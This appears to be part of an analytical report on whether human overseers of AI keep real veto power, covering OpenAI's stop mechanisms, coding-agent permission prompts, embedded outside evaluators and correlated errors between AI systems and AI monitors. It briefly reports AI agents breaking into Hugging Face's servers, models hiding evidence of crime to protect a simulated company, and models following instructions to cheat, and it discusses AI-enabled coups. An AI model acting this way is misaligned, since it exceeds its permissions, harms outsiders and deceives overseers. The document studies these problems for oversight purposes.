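GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, employs people who rate and correct the answers of Google's AI products. Bansal (2025) reported in *WIRED* that the firm had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some of the raters said they had been training their replacement, and internal documents seen by *WIRED* showed GlobalLogic using human ratings to build a system that would rate answers automatically. Two workers complained to the US labour board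 that the firm had dismissed them unfairly. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

As with the Facebook moderators in Nairobi, this shows how replaceable outsourced reviewers are, not that the client wanted more lenient decisions.

A smaller change the year before had more directly affected the raters' power to refuse. GlobalLogic's raters could previously skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. Rollet reported in *TechCrunch* in December 2024 that under new guidelines they could no longer do this, and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not. They could still skip a prompt if information was missing or if the content was harmful and needed special consent.

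Under the old rule, a rater with no medical training could keep their guess about a rare disease out of the data. Under the new rule, the guess goes in with a note, which helps only if someone reads it and discounts the rating. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which a layperson may be able to judge well enough, and that no rating directly changes its algorithms. This is a fair defence of the rule, but it also means that any one rater decides little.

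### Who can stop a training run?

During training, the engineers in charge can halt the computers, but every hour of delay is expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Instead of someone having to justify a halt, the team would have to justify continuing, much as Meta's product teams once had to wait for a risk reviewer.

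OpenAI calls full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) an "aspirational north star" and does not claim to have reached that standard. A company that both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough can lower its requirements when a training run is behind schedule.

Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two ways of stopping a model during the research stage. Monitoring software halts the job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

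The automatic halt is a hard block, while the 35-second stop is a kill switch that someone has to decide to use. A fast switch helps most when the engineer has clear instructions on when to press it, which Knight Capital's staff lacked, and knows that a false alarm will not count against them.

The review before staff use covers a risk that release reviews miss. An unreleased model can already be writing code and running experiments inside the company, so it could cause harm before launch. But this review is also easier to rush, because the people waiting for the new model are the reviewers' own colleagues.

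### Permission prompts in coding agents

Many of those colleagues use coding agents, AI systems that read files, write programs and run commands on a computer. An agent could delete the wrong folder or send private data to a stranger, so it normally pauses before certain actions and asks the user for permission. If the user does nothing, the agent waits. The user can veto each of these actions with one click.

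In March 2026 Anthropic reported that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. This figure is as hard to interpret as any other override rate, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a user may reject one only because they would have done it differently. But users who approve that many prompts get a lot of practice at clicking through them, as Citigroup's traders did with their pop-up warnings.

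Some users stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which is plausible. But people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted it more from the start, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the agent now acts unless the user stops it, whereas a prompt makes it wait for approval. As with live monitoring of trades, an interruption can come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file.

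AI companies have since begun to offer a middle option, in which another AI model checks the agent's proposed actions, lets routine ones through, and stops or questions risky ones. If a user was approving nearly everything, this may well be stricter than the user's own review. But the user also sees fewer decisions, and so has fewer chances to notice when the checking model gets one wrong.

### Has a user who switches off the prompts lost anything?

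In one sense, a developer who turns off approval prompts while working alone on their own project keeps the power to refuse. They gave up the prompts for convenience, can turn them back on at any time, and can't be replaced with a more compliant user. The Polish advisers, by contrast, lost their veto because a manager took it away, and Meta's risk reviewers lost theirs because the company redesigned the process.

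The comparison fails when people other than the developer are also at risk. If the agent works on a hospital's booking system, the prompts also protect patients, who never agreed to automatic approval. The developer can waive their own protection but has no obvious right to waive the patients'. An employer can deal with this by preventing staff from turning off the prompts for certain systems, though this slows work.

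Employers can also push developers towards automatic approval without ordering it. Suppose two developers have the same workload. One reads every prompt and finishes eight tasks a week, while the other approves everything automatically and finishes twelve. If their manager counts tasks, the careful developer has a reason to switch, and in the settings the switch will look like a free choice. The same problem arose at naviHealth, where the target was agreement rather than speed.

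The power to switch the prompts back on also becomes less useful with time. Someone who has not looked at the agent's commands for six months may no longer recognise a dangerous one. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, such a user has kept causal power but lost some epistemic access.

### The OpenAI board, November 2023

OpenAI's board, which had the most formal authority at the company, tested its veto in 2023. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

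Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to remove Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

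No shareholder could have dismissed these directors, so they were formally very well protected from removal. But they couldn't enforce their decision, because the staff and the main investor could, in effect, replace the employer. If the directors had refused to give way, they would have kept control of a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same systems at Microsoft.

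The directors did get concessions in return for leaving. Altman and Brockman did not rejoin the board immediately, and OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation. A veto may therefore give overseers some bargaining power even if it is later overturned.

The case is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted hastily and had not given Altman a chance to respond. Employees who feared for their company had good reason to object to that process.

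Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports, for example, that he told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, answered Toner's criticisms by pointing to the WilmerHale findings.

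Both accounts can be partly right. A board that cannot rely on what it is told about safety reviews has both a trust problem and a safety problem. The board had the formal authority to stop a release, but it used its power to remove the chief executive, the decision that staff and investors were most determined to reverse.

### Who advises and who can block a release?

OpenAI has since given several groups a part in release decisions. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* assigns the expert work to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group's members have studied the risks most closely, but they have no veto and work for the people who can overrule them.

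The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update for that year's Paris summit that the committee could delay a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the committee under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The agreements also let the committee halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds.

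| Who | Power over a release | Who can overrule or remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | The boards of the company and the Foundation |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt | The Foundation's board |
| Outside evaluators | Report what they find | OpenAI, which controls their access |

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that it formally requested delays to two models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for the Foundation to keep control of the company. Such requests are probably hard to ignore, because the committee can also issue orders. But these two requests don't show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a launch that the leadership was determined to go ahead with.

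The coalition also doubts that the nonprofit has enough staff and access to oversee the company properly. If the coalition is right, the weak point is getting information, because the committee's part-time directors depend on others to tell them when something is wrong, and most of those people are OpenAI employees.

Sometimes the leadership itself says no. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that a finished model can fail a review and that the company will accept some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about whether a subordinate's objection would have been enough if the leadership had wanted to go ahead.

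### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's safety researchers are among the people who could alert the committee. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

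*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, gives the fullest account of both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared in his work with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired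 all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policy allowed. A company that develops dangerous technology needs confidentiality rules and must be able to enforce them against safety staff too. But an employer who wanted to punish an awkward researcher would probably cite such a rule, because anyone who works with outside evaluators handles sensitive material all the time.

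None of the three is known to have had a veto over a release, but their dismissals may have affected what information reaches the people who do. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal. If that is right, the dismissals did damage whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee deciding whether to tell METR about a problem needs to know what is allowed, but has learned only that OpenAI treated three people as having overstepped.

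The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The Safety and Security Committee could in principle ask to see the investigation. That would be a useful check, because the committee's members do not report to the managers who made the decision.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators seem to solve part of this problem, because an AI company cannot fire another organisation's staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei's essay describes their role as verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess models, but does not mention approving anything.

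Anthropic is giving independent researchers employee-level access, starting with METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

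OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are tighter. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
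| Planned length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the team can see | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can have redacted | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Announced power to stop a release | None | None | None |

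At OpenAI, METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve the models, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices and notes that OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

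### What the evaluators can learn from staff

Some of the criticism concerns conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

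Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, since one employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager disregarded a failed test, and no document records it, OpenAI can decline to confirm the claim. Apollo may then report only that OpenAI declined and how this limited its conclusions.

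These rules matter more because of the October dismissals. An engineer who is not on the list would have to tell OpenAI about the conversation, a few weeks after the company fired a researcher who says he was dismissed for how he talked to METR. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

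### Who controls the report?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an evaluator can achieve without a veto, and how much the company can still withhold. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A separate agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the six embedded researchers.

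In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated from its figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

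An employee who noticed the gap between 1.97 and "not yet 2" could have raised it internally and lost the argument. METR could publish, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, especially for anyone who worries that AI is already progressing too fast. Still, readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion, and if METR had been wrong, few outsiders could have shown it.

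A company can also influence a report's effect by controlling when it is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers accept similar delays so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before someone repairs it. But a warning published a month after a launch cannot affect the decision to release.

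Transluce faces a stricter limit. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it cannot warn the public about a model before OpenAI releases it. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can complain to it directly. Because the committee can halt a release, this is the closest any of the evaluators comes to a veto, though it works only if the report arrives in time and the committee is willing to act.

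### Who can send the evaluators home?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes the team's access better than its authority. A bank examiner works for a government agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no. Writing in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, Gyges argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, that METR's staff of about 35 was far too small, and that METR was too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models for research.

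The October terms partly address this, because Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but they do not make METR's presence a legal requirement. Anthropic has also pledged, with other companies in a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it could keep that pledge by using another evaluator if METR became too awkward. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators and mentions talks with others.

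Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's main business includes helping clients adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's models. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may not need Anthropic's money, but it has more to lose from a quarrel than a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

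The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, but it chose Transluce, must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. No one can yet back-check evaluators whose evidence is confidential, except perhaps another evaluator with the same access.

Having several evaluators could therefore help or hurt. If they examine the same thing separately and each can publish, a company that wants to suppress bad news has to drop all of them at once. If each examines something different, as at OpenAI, the company can drop one and no other evaluator will examine what that one did.

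An AI company would be embarrassed to throw out an evaluator in the middle of an assessment, which gives METR, Apollo and Transluce some protection. A short pilot offers less, because the company can let it end and not arrange another assessment. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, and the two have not agreed final terms for the larger assessment they intend for early 2027. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But if the second assessment never happens, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the pilot went badly or was more effective than OpenAI wanted.

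## When is replacing the human overseer an improvement?

A company that drops an evaluator may want to avoid scrutiny, or it may have found a better evaluator. The same is true of an employer that replaces a reviewer with software. If the software catches more errors, the people affected by the decisions are better off, even if the employer only wanted to save money.

### The case for software

People disagree, so the result of a review depends partly on who does it. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT often disagreed, even after OpenAI had screened them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used language questions that had each been answered by 100 people. In a sample of 1,000 questions, which deliberately included ambiguous ones, at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179. If a benefit claim depends on a judgement like this, the claimant may win or lose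 depending on who reviews it. Software can come much closer to applying one standard to everyone.

Software also does not get tired. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons firms will prefer AI workers, along with the ease of copying them. In the grading workshop described earlier, participants had to rush through student answers that a program could have read in full.

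Some review work injures the people who do it, as it did the traumatised Facebook moderators in Nairobi. If software can recognise footage of killings as reliably as the moderators did, an employer needs a strong reason to keep making people watch it. Wanting a person in the process is not a strong reason if that person can rarely change the outcome.

Employers can test software more thoroughly than they can test people. They can run a proposed automated check on 50,000 old cases overnight, adjust it and run it again. A human reviewer can't look at the same file twice with fresh eyes, and may be more careful during a test than on an ordinary working day.

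A frightened overseer may also already offer little protection. If a reviewer approves everything because they would lose their job for refusing, a program that blocks even one in ten bad decisions is an improvement.

### Do people improve on the AI's decisions?

Reviewers can make a good system's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone, in units of Hedges' *g*. This is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

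The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One study in the collection used the same design for different tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
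| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is awkward for human oversight, because organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older and simpler than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces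 the shortfall to 0.20.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the latest models. But its results closely match those of the 2024 analysis, even though the two share almost no studies.

Individual studies from 2026 are more mixed. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71%, yet people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI outscored people by an average of 19 percentage points. Combining the two beat both on 122 questions where the AI was unsure, but the best versions of each method beat the AI by only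 0.2 to 0.3 points. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a contest to predict how new ventures would perform, averaging the best human expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the model alone.

The best models are now well ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there are probably fewer tasks on which a person can still raise average accuracy. Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers is consistent with this.

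These experiments are weaker evidence about vetoes, because in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision and could overrule the AI in either direction. An overseer with just a veto can only block what the system approves, so they can add needless refusals but not harmful approvals.

Suppose the overseer of a loan system blocks 10 harmful loans and 200 good ones. The veto adds 190 mistakes overall, but it is still worth having if a harmful loan does more than 20 times as much damage as blocking a good one. A veto is therefore more likely to be worth having in a system that approves drug doses, where some mistakes are thousands of times worse than others, than in one that sorts holiday photos, where no mistake is even 20 times worse than another.

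### Who can change the settings?

A company that owns the software that checks its work can make the check more lenient without anyone resigning or objecting. This argument against replacement assumes that the company can change the settings on its own, that it would want to, and that human reviewers would have resisted an instruction to be more lenient.

Experiments give some evidence that people would resist. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote instructions for an agent that reported die rolls or taxable income on their behalf, and cheating paid more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of such instructions in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game.

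The participants also cheated more when they did not have to ask for it explicitly. When they reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose the honest setting. An automated check often has a similar setting, such as the risk score above which it blocks a decision. A manager who would never tell a reviewer to ignore dangerous cases might be comfortable raising that threshold from 0.3 to 0.4.

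The sums at stake were small, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions made the models much more honest. The human agents were strangers recruited online, who risked a small bonus by refusing. Real reviewers are employees who risk their salaries, so they may resist less.

Managers can also make human reviewers more lenient without giving an improper order, by setting targets or choosing whom to hire and dismiss. Software has an advantage here because it can record every change to its settings, while a manager's hint to a reviewer may leave no trace.

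A company is more likely to want a weaker check if its mistakes mostly harm other people, as a welfare office's mistakes mostly harm claimants.

The assumption that the company controls the settings is the easiest to remove. A regulator, a customer or an independent firm could control the check instead, much as US brokers alone control the limits on clients who trade through them. The company would then have to persuade an outsider to weaken the check. But this may be no harder than persuading an employee if the outsider depends on the company for most of its income.

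### When the check makes the same mistakes

An automated check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the system it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

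The formula for shared mistakes appears in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Let *p*₁ be the share of dangerous cases that the system wrongly accepts, and *p*₂ the share that the check would wrongly accept. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often. The share of dangerous cases that both accept is

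*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to screen prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. Out of every 10,000 dangerous prescriptions, the system wrongly clears 1,000, or 10%. A pharmacist then reviews whatever it clears. Working alone, the pharmacist would clear 20% of all dangerous prescriptions by mistake, while a new automated check would clear only 5%. Both raise the same number of false alarms, so the automated check is clearly the more accurate of the two. But the hospital needs to know how many of the system's own 1,000 mistakes each would let through:

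| Second check | Error rate alone | Correlation with the system's errors | Dangerous prescriptions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, unrelated errors | 5% | 0 | 50 |
| Pharmacist, unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 200 |
| Automated, different model family | 5% | 0.26 | 220 |
| Automated, same model family | 5% | 0.36 | 285 |
| Pharmacist, influenced by the system | 20% | 0.10 | 320 |

The error rates are invented. The correlations for the automated checks are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models judging whether statements were true. They used one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. For two models of the same family, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.218, or 2.85% of the 10,000.

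The automated check has a quarter of the pharmacist's error rate but lets through 285 dangerous prescriptions instead of 200. A test on a random sample of dangerous prescriptions would have led the hospital to expect the check to miss 5% of them. In use, it misses 28.5%, because the dangerous prescriptions that reach it are ones a similar model has already failed to catch.

However, a pharmacist who sees the system's verdict first may start to share its mistakes and lose this advantage. A correlation of just over 0.07 between their mistakes makes the pharmacist worse than the same-family check, and at 0.10 missed prescriptions reach 320. If the pharmacist's judgement is unrelated to either model's, the hospital does best by keeping both checks and letting either block a prescription. Only 20% of the 285, or 57, would then get through, but the hospital would have to pay the pharmacist's salary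 and deal with more false alarms.

Using another developer's model as the checker may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families and found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted barely changed. It was 8.9% for mixed pairs, against 9.8% or 8.4% for pairs from the same family, depending on the method. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation between their errors.

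Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Human panels also share mistakes, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This estimate treats people as interchangeable, and ten reviewers with the same training and manager would probably be equivalent to fewer.

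Average correlations can also understate how often every check fails together, which is the worst case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including several of that summer's best. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or about 5%, which is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but an organisation that wants to prevent rare disasters should measure joint failures directly.

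Some automated checks avoid the problem because they work completely differently from the system they check. A fixed limit on the size of a trade, for example, uses no model that could misread the same data as the trading algorithm. Organisations can also test two models for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues do this by giving both models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake, even if nobody knows which statement is true. But the test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because it can't distinguish this from both models being right.

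### Who would tell outsiders?

Besides judging cases, a human reviewer can tell a journalist, a regulator or a court what the employer is doing. STAT, for example, learned of naviHealth's targets partly from former employees. This protects people only if a reviewer sees the wrongdoing, recognises it and is willing to take the risk of reporting it, and if somebody outside then acts.

Someone is more likely to report an improper instruction when more reviewers receive it. Suppose an employer gives one to 20 reviewers, each of whom has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the employer has replaced them with software maintained by three engineers, with the same 10% chance each, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These figures assume that people decide independently. If everyone has just watched a colleague lose their job for speaking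 out, both figures could be far lower.

Software may not make up for the missing reports. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 recent language models in a simulated company where they could hide evidence of fraud and violent crime. Most hid it to protect the company's profits, although some refused. The researchers built the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows that models can behave this way but not how often they would at a real company.

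Many human overseers never report anything either. A clerk who handles one file at a time may miss a pattern that would be obvious across 10,000 files. Others may fear their supervisors, as some of the Polish job-centre clerks did. An automated log that goes straight to a regulator doesn't depend on a clerk being willing to speak up.

But a log contains only what its designers chose to record. A reviewer might notice things no regulator would have thought to ask for, such as a manager joking about a test result or difficult files no longer arriving.

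### Power that depends on cooperation

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument about whole societies. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, so they have to keep enough of those people willing to cooperate. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order. If AI systems do this work, governments will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore what those citizens want.

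Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply a similar argument to seizures of power in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work of those soldiers and officials, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

Both arguments assume that the need for cooperation has restrained the powerful. It has not always done so. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states which depended on people still committed genocide, but they claim that such states could not survive indefinitely without meeting people's basic needs. Dependence on people therefore limits abuse only very loosely.

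The arguments also assume that AI will be able to replace most of the people whose cooperation matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share. AI's rapid progress in 2026 has made that assumption easier to accept for office work than it was a year ago, but replacing an army would take far more than better language models.

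AI systems would not necessarily obey every order either. Under Anthropic's published principles, its Claude models should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*. A model trained this way might refuse more reliably than a soldier who fears a court martial. But Anthropic can rewrite those principles, and a government could train a model on different ones. A leader who controls a model's training may be able to secure obedience by changing only that model, instead of having to win over or replace thousands of soldiers.

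Replacing one overseer hardly affects this restraint. A benefits office that automates a clerk's job does not make a coup easier, and its software may well decide more fairly than the clerk did. But if every office does the same, a government could end up having to persuade very few people. No single office has a reason to consider that risk, so replacements that each look sensible can together leave society worse off. The concern is much more serious for officials who authorise arrests, surveillance or the use of force than for moderators who remove spam.

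### When should software take over?

Software should take over a check if it would catch more of the system's actual mistakes than the person does under real working conditions. Comparing the two on a random sample of cases can give the wrong answer, as it did at the imaginary hospital. Testing the person in a quiet room, with no targets to meet and no manager to please, can also give the wrong answer.

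This comparison needs many similar cases and reliable information about their outcomes. Scam detection has both, since platforms handle huge numbers of attempts and victims complain. Mistakes are usually small, and the platform can restore an account it wrongly blocked. If someone outside the product team controls the settings, having a person review every case would mostly delay decisions and expose more users to scams.

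A company makes only a few decisions a year about whether to release a powerful AI model, so it can't measure how often a check gets them wrong. It may also be unable to undo a bad one. The model doing the checking may have been trained on much the same data as the model under review, and most of the harm could fall on people outside the company. In these conditions, higher average accuracy is weak evidence that software can safely replace a person.

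The human overseer still has to add something that the software lacks. A release reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of the test results will probably share its mistakes, and one who expects to be dismissed for refusing may not report the mistakes they do notice. The company would then be paying for a human check that adds little protection beyond what the software already provides.

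## Which protections keep a veto real, and what do they cost?

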